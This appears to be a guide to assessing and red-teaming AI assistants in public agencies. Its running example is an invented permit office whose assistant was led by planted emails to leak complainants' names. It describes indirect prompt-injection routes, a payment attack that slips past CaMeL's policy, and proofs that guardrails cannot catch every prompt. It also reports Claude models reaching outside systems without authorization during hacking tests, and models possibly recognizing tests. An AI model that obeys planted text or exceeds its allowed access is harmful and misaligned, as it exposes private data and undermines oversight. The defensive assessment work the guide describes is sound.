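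OpenAI acknowledges that even with Lockdown Mode on, planted instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong, and data may still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, the setting does not automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. An assessor who finds Lockdown Mode turned on should therefore also check which apps the organization allows.

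### Where to enforce a compensating control

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts defences by where they act: the prompt, the model, the application or the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. Defences in the prompt or the model are easy to add, but they can't stop what happens after an attacker misleads the model. Defences in the application can, because they restrict what the agent may do.

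The application enforces the permit office's rule, which is enough as long as the assistant can contact the outside world only through the mail software. If the agency later lets the assistant run code to analyse spreadsheets, a planted instruction could lead it to write code that contacts an outside server without using the mail software. That code would still need the kernel to open the connection, so a kernel-level rule could block it.

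Lower-level rules are less able to take account of what the data means. A kernel rule can identify the server a program is trying to reach, but it could not easily distinguish a harmless email from one that contains a complainant's name. The agency may need a rule at each level.

### Whether good architecture makes red-teaming unnecessary

Compensating controls can seem to make red-teaming pointless. The argument for that conclusion has three steps:

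1. Assume that a model given untrusted text might produce any output. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend exactly this assumption, and add that a model given private information might reveal it.
2. Design the system so that no output can cause serious harm.
3. How often the model obeys an attacker then no longer matters, so nobody needs to measure it.

The argument works for the permit office's outside email. Once an assessor has verified the rule, it makes little difference whether the model requests a forbidden email in 3 percent of attempts or in 30 percent. The second step is the difficult one, because somebody has to foresee every harmful output and write a rule that blocks it.

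Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, show how easily a sensible rule can miss an attack. They examine CaMeL, a defence in which the agent makes its plan from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text. In one test setting, CaMeL's policy allows an agent to send money only if the recipient's name comes from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, an instruction planted on the web page can raise the amount. The policy still permits the payment because the recipient is Joe.

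The same policy also blocks legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the recipient's details may appear only in that email, in which case the agent can't pay it. Complaints from users will then push the owner to loosen the policy.

Xiang and colleagues consider some loosening of plans and permissions unavoidable for general-purpose agents. When an agent fixes a program, the files it needs only become clear from the error messages, so it has to revise its plan and permissions as it works. Each revision gives outside text another chance to influence the agent. They prefer fixed rules where these are enough. Where a decision depends on context, they would let a model judge it, but show the model only a short, structured description of the proposed change instead of the raw text. They would leave ambiguous requests to the user, since even a perfect model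 cannot determine which emails a particular person considers "urgent".

They also explain why a rigid design can look better in tests than it is. Only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the test framework CAISI used, require an agent to change its plan or policy partway through, so a defence that forbids such changes loses few points for usefulness.

An agency with a good architecture still needs a red team, but the team can spend less time counting how often the model obeys planted text and more time looking for harmful actions that the rules allow, such as overpaying Joe.

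### Whether red-teaming makes control lists unnecessary

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends making active adversarial testing central to audits of security and misuse risks, rather than relying only on checklists, because penetration testers can find critical weaknesses that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed. It also recommends that such tests complement in-house security work, not replace it. Although attackers do not work through control lists, the paper therefore only partly supports spending an organization's whole budget on people who imitate them.

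Without the list, red-teaming could miss a serious problem at the permit office. Suppose the office's mail software deletes its log after a week. The red team reads the log every day during the exercise, so it never notices. If the agency discovers in May that a real attack took place in March, it cannot find out whose names leaked or whom to warn. An assessor who compares the log settings with the requirement would find this problem in minutes.

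Claims for control assessment should also be modest, because the case for using it on AI systems rests mainly, for now, on experience with conventional software, which still makes up most of an AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the methods for testing compliance with AI security standards as underdeveloped. It calls for studies of whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same results, whether organizations that score well have fewer incidents, and whether poorly designed assessments give a false sense of security.

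### When an organization cannot afford both

Cost is the most practical of the three objections, and small organizations can't dismiss it, but they can make both kinds of test much cheaper.

When assessing controls, an agency can reuse others' assessments of cloud services. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* allows the use of results from any independent assessment service that the program recognizes. The agency can also save time by putting its own checks in a sensible order. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* advises assessors to identify controls they can check by applying the same method to the same object. In the permit office, one check of the assistant's account settings would provide evidence about which documents the assistant can access and whether it can send mail.

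*AI Security Priorities* suggests that software tools could soon verify access controls on a model's weights and detect misconfigured infrastructure. That would leave assessors more time for questions that need judgement.

A small red-team exercise with one well-chosen goal is more useful than a shallow search for every weakness. The permit office could ask two people to spend two days trying to get a complainant's name out of the system. If they succeeded even once, that would be enough to justify the mail rule, though failing would prove little.

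Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that defenders stop when an attack would cost more than the attacker would gain from it. An office that holds little of value can therefore reasonably stop earlier than a bank.

An agency that lacks the resources to test a capability can remove it instead. For example, if employees send every email themselves, the agency doesn't need to test whether the assistant can send one to a stranger.

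### Matching depth to data and actions

How much testing a system needs depends on what an attacker could do by controlling the model. David C equates the worst case with giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Before any testing, the permit office can therefore ask what a stranger could read, send or change with the assistant's account.

Several published schemes already vary the depth of assessment, but each deals with only part of the problem:

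- NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* includes penetration testing only for high-impact systems.
- FedRAMP is stricter. Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises (M)(H)* lists penetration testing at all three levels and red-team exercises at the moderate and high levels.
- For the depth of individual checks, NIST distinguishes basic, focused and comprehensive work. With a document, for example, a basic check looks for required content and obvious errors, while a comprehensive one analyses the document in detail.
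- OpenAI ranks what apps can do under Lockdown Mode. It advises against any use of untrusted apps, and against letting a trusted app write or send anything if an attacker might see the result. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky.

A FedRAMP authorization does not show whether anyone has attacked the model. According to FedRAMP's *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises*, a cloud provider must run an exercise or hire an assessor to run it, and an independent assessor must validate the test plan and the report. But the control does not specify which exercises to run. The plan might cover deceptive phone calls but not text planted for the model to read, so an agency should ask to see it.

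Impact ratings also don't measure how easily an outsider can reach a system's data. A system that searches documents written only by staff and one that reads email from strangers and can reply can both be rated moderate. The second gives an outsider a much easier route to the data, even if the data is equally sensitive. The tiers below, which account for both data and actions, are a proposal based on the arguments above. No study has tested them.

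| What the system can reach and do | Control assessment | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| It uses only public information, and a person reads every answer | Basic checks | A few hours by the agency's own staff, using published attacks |
| It uses internal data but cannot send anything out or change records | Focused checks, especially of who can see which documents | A few days of attempts to mislead users or show them other people's data |
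| It uses internal data, reads outsiders' text, and can send data out or change records | Focused checks, with comprehensive checks of any rule that blocks a harmful action | An independent team that adapts its attacks and makes hundreds of attempts at each serious outcome |
| It can send out highly sensitive data or take actions that nobody can reverse, such as payments | Comprehensive checks | Several weeks by an independent team with full knowledge of the system, including conventional break-ins and a test of whether staff notice |

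The claims assistant from earlier sections belongs in the last row because it can email bank details. A payment assistant that reads only text written by staff also belongs there, since a dishonest employee could be the attacker. The permit office's assistant belongs in the third row, even with the mail rule, because it can still send internal data to partner agencies. If the agency removed the assistant's ability to send email and write to shared folders, and blocked outside images and links, the assistant would move to the second row. Employees would then have to send every message themselves, and the agency would have much less to test.

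## When a system must be assessed again

A system's tier and the test results behind it apply only to the version the agency tested. If someone lets the permit office's assistant issue refunds, it immediately moves into the strictest tier. Other changes are easier to miss, such as a vendor replacing the model, a developer adding a sentence to the system prompt, or a clerk connecting another folder of documents.

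An assessment can also go out of date without any change to the system, because somebody has invented a new attack. This happens to ordinary software too, but a new flaw there usually comes with a list of affected versions, and a scanner can check whether the agency runs one of them. Nobody can publish such a list for a new way of wording a planted letter, so the agency has to try it on its own assistant. Whole classes of attack can also be new. The latest draft of NIST's attack classification has a new, separate index for attacks on agents.

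| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or updates the model | Every success rate measured on the old model | Past attacks, then new ones written for the new model |
| A developer edits the system prompt | How the assistant treats planted text | Past attacks and a set of ordinary tasks |
| Someone connects a new source of documents | The map of who can put text in front of the model | Who can write to the source, then text planted in it |
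| Someone adds a tool or widens a permission | The worst that an attacker could do | The permission, then attacks aimed at the new action |
| Researchers publish a new attack | The claim that the team tried the known methods | The new attack, adapted to the agency's own letters |

### The triggers in official guidance

US guidance covers part of this table. The vulnerability scans in NIST's January 2026 outline are due at deployment, after significant changes and at risk-based intervals. DoD guidance from July 2025 applies to every AI system the US Department of Defense operates and has more triggers:

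- Security staff must review the controls at least once a year.
- They should scan for vulnerabilities and check the code whenever they add a model.
- At least at every reauthorization, they should look at the information the system now produces and reconsider its impact rating.
- If the system's risk posture changes, it should get a new authorization.

The scans both documents call for would find an outdated software library but would not show whether a new model follows instructions in a claimant's letter. An agency can use the same triggers for its red-team tests.

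The word "significant" is also hard to apply because even minor changes can alter a model's behaviour. For example, adding "be as helpful as possible" to the system prompt may make the assistant more willing to obey strangers. The agency can run a small set of tests after every change and use the results, rather than the size of the edit, to decide whether to do a deeper assessment.

A yearly review is a sensible minimum for account lists and log settings, but it is too slow for models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on three workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Participants found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and had to check new features against policy before switching them on.

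### When a more capable model uses the same tools

DoD authorizes the system that hosts a model, not the model itself. Adding a model to an authorized system therefore typically requires an assessment but no new authorization, unless the authorizing official decides that the risk has changed. The assessment requires evidence about the model, including where it came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of scans and security tests.

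Suppose the agency replaces the claims assistant's model with a more capable successor from the same vendor and leaves the system prompt, tools, account and network unchanged. A system owner could argue that the risk is the same, because the worst an attacker could do depends on the tools, and the account can still read the same claims and send the same emails.

The argument works for tools with narrow limits. If conventional software lets the assistant send mail only to approved addresses, a cleverer model can't send it anywhere else. It fails in three other situations:

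- **The old model was too clumsy to complete an attack.** A planted letter might ask the assistant to find the ten largest payments, look up each account number and split them among several emails. The old model lost track after the second step, and the new one may finish. The agency had been relying on a safeguard that nobody chose and nobody wrote down.
- **The new model can read more.** Instructions in faint handwriting, in a code or in a language the old model handled badly may have been harmless until now.
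- **A tool is open-ended.** What an attacker can do with a tool that runs code depends on the code the model can write. With such a tool, even the worst case may get worse.

The new model might also resist planted text better than the old one. The agency can't tell without testing, so it has to test before deciding about authorization. Suppose the official accepted the risk partly because all 300 planted letters failed against the old model, and six of the same letters work on the new one. If both models were equally easy to fool and the attempts were independent, all six successes would be against the new model less than 2 percent of the time. The evidence behind the official's decision no longer holds, so the system should go back for a new authorization.

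DoD's rule is therefore sound if someone first asks what the original authorization relied on. If it relied on permissions and software rules that an assessor has verified, a new model needs only an assessment. But the official should decide again if the authorization depended on how the old model behaved. The system owner should not make this determination alone, because the delay from a new authorization gives the owner a reason to avoid one. The same test applies to a smaller, cheaper model, which may be easier to fool.

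### Vassilev's argument that no fixed guardrails are enough

In December 2025 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argued in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that guardrails can never become good enough to make repeated testing unnecessary (Vassilev, 2025). NIST publicised the argument in June 2026, after a journal had published it. Vassilev defines a policy as the rule that determines which prompts an organization wants to block, and guardrails as whatever enforces that policy, including filters, training, monitoring and approval steps. He models all guardrails as a checker, a procedure that receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it.

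In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a fixed, consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Gregory Chaitin later found a version about the length of computer programs, which Vassilev adapts as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number, n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts are therefore beyond the reach of any program that short.
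3. Now write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs. It stops when the checker confirms, for some prompt, that no program of n bits or fewer outputs it. The search program then outputs that prompt.
4. The search program is itself short. It consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million, that is 20 bits.
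5. If the checker ever confirmed such a statement, a short program would output a prompt that no short program can output. That is impossible, so the checker never confirms one, even though infinitely many of these statements are true.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem covers real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. The limit gives defenders little practical help, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of just 20 tokens, far more than anyone could test.

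The weak step in the argument is the last one, from an unprovable statement to a successful attack. The checker can't confirm a statement about how short a program could produce the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt, which would stop every attack. The conclusion therefore needs the further assumptions that the guardrails must let legitimate requests through and that they sometimes cannot distinguish these from attacks.

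Vassilev supports that extra premise with examples, such as the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Such examples, together with the experiments in which adaptive attackers broke nearly every defence they attacked, are better evidence for the conclusion than the theorem is.

NIST recommends constant red-teaming, updating guardrails against each newly found attack, and limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

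Guardrails can still be useful despite the proof. Vassilev points out that it contains no recipe for an attack, and that prompts which beat an old policy may fail against an updated one. Limits on a system's actions can also still work, even though Vassilev counts approval steps and network protections as guardrails. The permit office's mail rule, for example, never has to judge a prompt because it only compares an address with a list.

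### A related theorem about approving programs

Some assistants write small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and a gatekeeper may have to approve each one before it runs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks whether fixed rules could approve every safe program and no unsafe one, if each approval must come with evidence a machine can check in finite time.

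No rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. A program can contain the instruction "If the rulebook approves this program, perform the forbidden action. Otherwise, do nothing." If the rulebook approves the program, the program is unsafe. A reliable rulebook must therefore withhold approval, but then the program does nothing, so the rulebook has left out a safe program. Adding a rule for this program creates a new rulebook, and somebody can write the same kind of program for that one.

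Running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the forbidden action, but no amount of observation can prove that a program will never perform it. With a time limit, it is possible to determine whether the program will perform the action within that time, but a checker that is always right may need about as long as running the program would take.

Vassilev concludes that some attacks will get through, whereas Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can keep out every unsafe program if it refuses whatever it cannot verify, including some safe programs. The Linux kernel handles certain small extension programs this way. A defender can also let a program run and block any forbidden action it attempts, as the permit office could do by blocking outside network connections.

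Pérez-Acle also tested how often the problem arises by accident. About 1.6 percent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. But when each of eight checkers faced a program written to defeat it, only the checker that ran its opponent for the entire time limit judged it correctly. Random tests can therefore make a checker look almost perfect even if a deliberate attacker would beat it every time.

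### Pinning versions and rerunning past attacks

Neither theorem establishes how often an agency should test. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring interval among the field's unsettled questions, so the intervals in the routine below are judgements.

The agency first needs to know what it is running. Many vendors let customers "pin" a model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of the newest one. The agency records that version together with the system prompt, search settings, filters and list of tools. For predictive systems, NIST likewise recommends including models and pipeline settings in the baseline configuration, the approved record of how a system is set up.

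Pinning a model version only postpones the move to a new one, because vendors retire old versions, but it gives the agency time to test the successor on a copy of the system before caseworkers use it. The host may still alter the filters around a pinned model. If a host offers no fixed versions, the agency can run a few stored attacks every night to improve its chances of noticing an unannounced change.

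The stored attacks come from earlier red-team exercises, real incidents and published research. After each change, a program runs them against the test copy and searches the test mail server for leaked data. The team needs to rerun each attack enough times to tell whether it still works. If an attack still succeeds at its old rate, p, about 3/p reruns give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. That is about 30 reruns for an attack that succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and about 100 for one that succeeded in 3 percent.

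The set should also include ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a harmless letter, because an assistant that refused to read any letter would resist every stored attack but be useless to caseworkers.

### Why passing old attacks says little about new ones

If an old attack works again, the agency knows that a repair has failed or that the change has undone it. The agency learns much less if every old attack fails, because the upper bound of 3/n applies only to attacks like those the team tried, and past attacks are not a sample of what an attacker will write next.

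The collection may be unusually easy to defend against, because developers have already seen it and may have added filters for its exact phrases.

Changing the model makes the old attacks even less informative, because testers designed them around the previous model's weaknesses. CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that known attacks can miss a great deal.

The team can reduce this problem by storing the goal and route of each attack as well as its text, then writing new versions for every rerun. It can also withhold some attacks from the developers. If the attacks the developers have seen stop working but the withheld ones still work, the repair has blocked particular wording without fixing the weakness.

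### Fresh testing and live monitoring

Only new attempts by people or programs that adapt can show how well the assistant resists new attacks. A reasonable start for the claims assistant, which can email bank details, would be a new manual exercise every six months and before any change of model, with different testers each time. The permit office could manage with one exercise a year, plus another whenever someone adds a tool.

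Between exercises, the agency has to watch the live system for warning signs such as refused tool requests and unrequested lookups of bank details. Some harms, such as a summary that omits a medical report, leave no such trace, so a caseworker has to compare a sample of summaries, perhaps 20 a week, with the original files.

DoD warns that attackers may also flood a system with queries to make monitoring more expensive. In certain cases, DoD's authorizing officials may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but they must justify the decision in the plan of action and obtain a policy exception.

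Participants in the NIST workshops reported that they often didn't know what to monitor, or what to do when they detected something odd. Logs scattered across services made monitoring harder, and the logs could expose private information. An agency can settle some of this in advance by restricting who may read the logs and deciding who receives each kind of alert. Someone on duty also needs the authority to revoke the assistant's permission to send email, without waiting for a meeting.

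Returning to the previous model version may not end an attack, because the planted letter remains in the files and the assistant may have saved a note based on it. Staff have to find and remove the letter and any such note before they restore the assistant's permissions. The team then adds the letter to its stored attacks and writes several new versions of it for the next rerun.

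## What the assessment should document

A team needs to know exactly what it ran the first time to rerun an attack a year later. When a vendor replaces the model, the authorizing official needs to know whether the original decision relied on the old model's behavior. The three standard federal documents (the assessment plan, the assessment report, and the plan of action and milestones) can hold this information, but for a generative AI system they need more detail about what the team tested, how often each attack worked, and which weaknesses nobody can remove.

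### Before testing

An authorization covers whatever is inside the system boundary, so the agency should settle the boundary first. For the claims assistant, the boundary would include the system prompt, search software, tools and stored letters, but not the hosted model. DoD requires a written agreement for connections that cross the boundary, partly because an agency's defenders might otherwise mistake the AI system's activity for an attack.

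| Record | What to include for generative AI | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model and its exact version | Nobody can tell which change made an old attack work again |
| Data | Every source the assistant can read, and who can write to it | The team overlooks a way to plant text |
| Tools | Each tool's permissions, and any limits that ordinary software enforces | The team underestimates the possible damage |
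| Threat model | The attacker's goal, access and number of attempts | Readers apply the results to an attacker the team never imitated |
| Rules of engagement | The host's written consent, and who may stop the test | The host blocks the test partway through |
| Success criteria | What counts as a success, how many attempts the team will make, and which result would change the decision | People redefine success after they see the results |

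The list of models is usually longer than staff expect. The claims assistant may use one model to write answers, another to turn passages into numbers for searching, and a third to filter planted text. The red team may add a fourth to judge the results. If a vendor won't disclose a version number, the plan should record this and the test dates. The agency should also keep the full text of the system prompt, because no one could repeat the test from a summary.

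The agency should date and sign the plan before the first attack. Testers will have good reasons to depart from it, such as finding an unexpected way into the system, and they can record each change as a dated amendment. Readers can then distinguish what the testers set out to examine from what they noticed afterward. Medical researchers register the outcomes they plan to measure before a trial begins for a similar reason.

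The assessor should copy the scope, threat model and success criteria from the assessment plan into the report, because the authorization package does not have to include the plan. Otherwise the authorizing official may see a success rate without knowing what the team counted as a success.

### During testing

The team should log what actually happened as well as the intended settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. A log of network connections could have revealed the mistake, whereas a record of the intended settings would have listed all four tests as offline.

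Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

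The January incident came to light only because Anthropic still had the transcript seven months later. A claims agency that makes a few hundred attempts can easily keep all of them. For each attempt, the log should contain:

- the time, the tester, and the versions of the model, system prompt and search settings
- the complete input, including any file the tester planted
- the passages the software retrieved, every tool request, and what each tool returned
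- the complete output, any network connections, and any change to the assistant's memory
- the verdict, who or what gave it, and whether a person checked it

Testers should log attempts that ended in a timeout or a blocked request separately from attacks the assistant resisted. If they exclude any attempts from the success rate, they should report how many and why.

These logs are sensitive because they contain working attacks. DoD includes test results in the material an organization has to dispose of securely when it retires an AI system. The agency should restrict access to the logs from the beginning and decide how long to keep them. It would be reasonable to keep them at least until the next exercise has rerun the attacks.

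### A specimen finding

The example below shows how to document the flaw in the permit office's email assistant. The office and all the figures are invented, and some details are new. The 200 test emails used 25 designs, with eight versions of each.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 4.1: A planted email makes the assistant send internal data to an outside address |
| Weakness class | 4: Text from outsiders can change what the assistant does |
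| Attacker and access | A stranger who can email the office but has no login |
| Outcome | The assistant sent internal data, including complainants' names, to the testers' address |
| Successes | 6 of 200 attempts, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6% if attempts are independent. All six came from two of the 25 designs |
| Conditions | A test copy with the live system's model version, system prompt and permissions. Testers playing employees asked the assistant to deal with the inbox. Each attempt began with an empty memory |
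| Severity | High. The affected employees can open about 4,000 complaints, and nobody can take back a leaked name |
| Affected controls | Information flow (AC-4) and boundary protection (SC-7), because no rule limited where the assistant could send mail. Access, logging and encryption worked as required |
| Fix | The mail software now rejects any message from the assistant to an address that is not on an approved list |
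| Retest | With rewritten emails, the assistant requested a forbidden message in 9 of 200 attempts. The mail software blocked all nine. A control assessor read the code and confirmed the rule |
| Residual risk | The model still follows some planted text. Data could leave through a partner's mailbox, a draft reply, an image or a shared folder, and a summary could be false |
| Owner | The head of the permit division, who can revoke the assistant's permission to send email |
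| Review date | May 3, 2027, or before any change to the model, tools or approved list |

Apart from the number of attempts, much of this would also appear in a finding about ordinary software. How the successes cluster also matters. The two designs that worked together succeeded in six of 16 attempts, or about 38 percent, so an attacker who found one of them would need far fewer emails than the overall rate of 3 percent suggests. The clustering also means that the interval of 1 to 6 percent is probably too narrow.

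The retest entry has to give both the "0 of 200" result and the nine requests that the mail rule blocked. From the first result alone, an official could think that the model had become harder to fool. The blocked requests show that the model still follows planted text and that the office depends entirely on the mail rule for protection.

The report should also list the attack paths the team did not test and explain why. For the permit office, these might include instructions in photographs of documents, emails in languages other than English, attacks by a dishonest employee, and attacks spread over several weeks. The team may also have left out the host's servers because the host refused permission to attack them. An official who reads this list can ask for another test or accept the gap. Without the list, the official could take the absence of findings about photographs to mean that the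 system had passed.

### Whether flaws that nobody can patch need a different report

MITRE's SAFE-AI framework leaves the requirements for the assessment report and the plan of action unchanged. Kressel and colleagues want assessment teams to stay productive within processes they already know. An official who oversees 40 systems can then read every report in the same format, and the existing fields have room to explain residual risk.

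Sinha and colleagues argue that red teams should change their reporting because many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. They propose recording each weakness as a class and each working attack separately, a scheme modelled on two public catalogues for ordinary software. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of flaw, such as command injection, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns a number to each flaw found in a particular product. They also want system owners to document mitigations other than patches.

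How the permit office records a weakness affects what its official will see next year. Suppose the office records one weakness, "assistant emails data to strangers", and closes it when the mail rule passes its retest. The plan of action would have no open entry about planted text, although the model obeyed such text nine times in the retest. A new manager who wanted to give the assistant access to a messaging service could find no reason for caution in the plan. If the office had recorded the weakness as a class, the entry would still be open.

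An attacker can reword an email endlessly, so a team that recorded every version separately could fill the plan with hundreds of entries. The office can avoid this by grouping attacks by the route they use and the fix they need. Two emails that the same mail rule would stop belong in one entry, even if their wording differs. An email that gets data out through an image needs a different fix, so it belongs in a separate entry.

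A vulnerability can also be assigned to the wrong class. EchoLeak's public record, for example, classifies it as command injection, so a reader who looks up the standard fix will find advice that does not fully work for a language model.

The two proposals can be combined because Kressel and colleagues are concerned with what the federal documents must contain, and Sinha and colleagues with what a red team should put in them. The permit office can keep the standard forms and link two entries by number, as in the specimen finding. Sinha and colleagues have the better argument about content, because a single closed entry would leave out the fact that matters most to the next decision.

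### A plan of action without a closing date

A plan of action normally gives each weakness a completion date, but the office does not have one for planted text. A date five years away would be a guess, and people learn to ignore a list when one of its entries is permanently overdue.

In its guidance, the Defense Department expects owners to close the unmitigated risks in the plan, but it also addresses serious scan findings that nobody can fix before deployment. The official can then refuse to authorize the system or justify its use in the plan, noting the "residual risks that cannot be remediated". That passage concerns scans of infrastructure and applications, so applying it to prompt injection extends its scope, but the reasoning carries over well.

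For the permit office, the two linked entries might look like this:

| | Class 4: outsiders' text can change what the assistant does | Finding 4.1: data sent to an outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Open, accepted by the official | Closed on November 3, 2026, after the retest |
| Meaning of the date | The acceptance expires on May 3, 2027 | The assessor confirmed the repair |
| Work due | Block outside images by January, ask partners to turn off forwarding by February, and run new attacks by April | Rerun the attack after each change |
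| What would reopen the decision | A new tool, a new way for data to leave, or a real attack | Any message that gets past the rule |

The dates in the class entry are for work that people can finish. When the acceptance expires, the official has to renew it, ask for more safeguards or withdraw permission to operate. Each renewal should compare the latest results with the earlier ones, because repeating the same paragraph every six months would make the entry a formality.

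Some organizations may prefer to keep accepted risks out of the plan because they think it should contain only work. They could record those risks in the authorization letter instead. This keeps the plan short, but the owner updates the plan regularly, while the letter may go unread until it expires. An organization that uses the letter should at least refer to it in the plan.

According to Kressel and colleagues, an organization can accept residual risk, transfer it to another party, ignore it, or handle it in some other way, such as buying insurance or preparing for an incident. The official's decision should state which of these the agency has chosen. Ignoring a risk is hard to defend in writing, and insurance might pay for notifying complainants but would not make their names secret again. The decision should also name the evidence it depends on, which for the permit office would be the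 mail rule and its verification, not the 3 percent success rate. Then, if the vendor changes the model, the next official can see that the main safeguard is still in place.

### How the Defense Department assembles its package

The Defense Department authorizes the infrastructure that hosts a model, not the model itself, so developers and security staff put the model through a shorter procedure called Assess Only. They add the results to the infrastructure's authorization package, which a control assessor reviews before it goes to the authorizing official.

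Besides the model's origin, training background and security test results, DoD asks for change management documents, a software bill of materials where applicable, and the results of broader tests of whether the model works as intended.

DoD expects authorizing officials to use performance measurements in their decisions about risk, but does not hold them responsible for a model's performance. It acknowledges that there is no "one-size-fits-all answer" to how much cybersecurity evidence is sufficient. A system with inadequate evidence can receive only a limited authorization with conditions, and its owner has to list the deficiencies in the plan of action.

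Combining the evidence in one package lets an official see both that a model arrived with poor test results and that the surrounding software gives it wide permissions. Each fact might seem tolerable in a separate file. Another organization can also reuse the evidence about a model, provided it checks that the evidence suits its own use.

A model's test results may come from a setting very different from the system awaiting authorization. Suppose testers planted text in documents that a model summarized, and the model had no tools. Even excellent results would provide no evidence about whether the same model would misuse an email account. The package should therefore list the system prompt, tools and filters the testers used next to those of the system awaiting authorization. If the two differ in ways that matter, the official should treat the old results as background and ask for a test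 of the complete system.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires AI suppliers to produce documentation, some of it about adversarial testing. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had to keep technical documentation since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Companies have until August 2, 2027, to bring older models into compliance.

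Providers of the most capable models, those the Act considers to pose systemic risk, must also conduct and document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

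An agency could adopt both ideas. Random samples let an official see ordinary failures as well as the testers' most striking successes, and check whether the judge's verdicts were sensible. The agency could also use the statement of when the explanation would fail as its list of events that require it to reopen a decision.

The reports will help less, because the public may see only summaries. The code also focuses on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so a thorough report need not cover whether a neighbour's name can leak from a permit office.

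Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for benefits. An assistant that only prepares summaries might fall outside this category, depending on how much it influences the decision. Providers of high-risk systems must keep test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and must keep the technical documentation for ten years. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since backed postponing them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

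### System cards, flaw reports and safety cases

Developers' system cards become public sooner than most of this documentation. An agency can use them to compare models, but they describe developers' tests of their own products. They do not cover the agency's tools or name the person at the agency who must fix a problem.

A flaw report has the narrower purpose of telling the people who can repair a product what went wrong. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and publishes the details afterward. The discoverers of EchoLeak waited about five months to publish. The permit office should report finding 4.1 to the assistant's vendor, because other customers' assistants may also be able to email anyone. The report would include the product version, the steps, the success rate and the effect, but not the office's documents. The shared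 form that Longpre and colleagues built can send one report to several organizations.

The vendor can close the route by adding address limits to the product, but it can't remove the weakness class. The office should limit its own assistant without waiting for the vendor. It can record the vendor's promised repair date as a milestone and keep the mail rule in place afterward.

A safety case starts from the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and supports it with a structured argument and evidence. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain have had to prepare safety cases since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organized much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that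 the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

The permit office could write a much smaller safety case for the conclusion that a stranger's email cannot make the assistant send complainants' names outside the office:

1. The assistant can send messages only through the office's mail software. The evidence is the list of its permissions and network connections.
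2. The mail software rejects every address that is not on the approved list. The evidence is the code review and the retest.
3. No approved mailbox forwards mail to an outside account. The evidence is a promise from each partner agency.
4. No image, link or shared folder can carry the data out. The office has no evidence for this yet.

The last two claims show that the conclusion is premature. A control-by-control report might contain the same facts, but readers would have to work out how they fit together. The writers of a safety case may start with the answer they want and gather evidence for it, so an independent red team should try to disprove each claim and look for routes that the argument leaves out.

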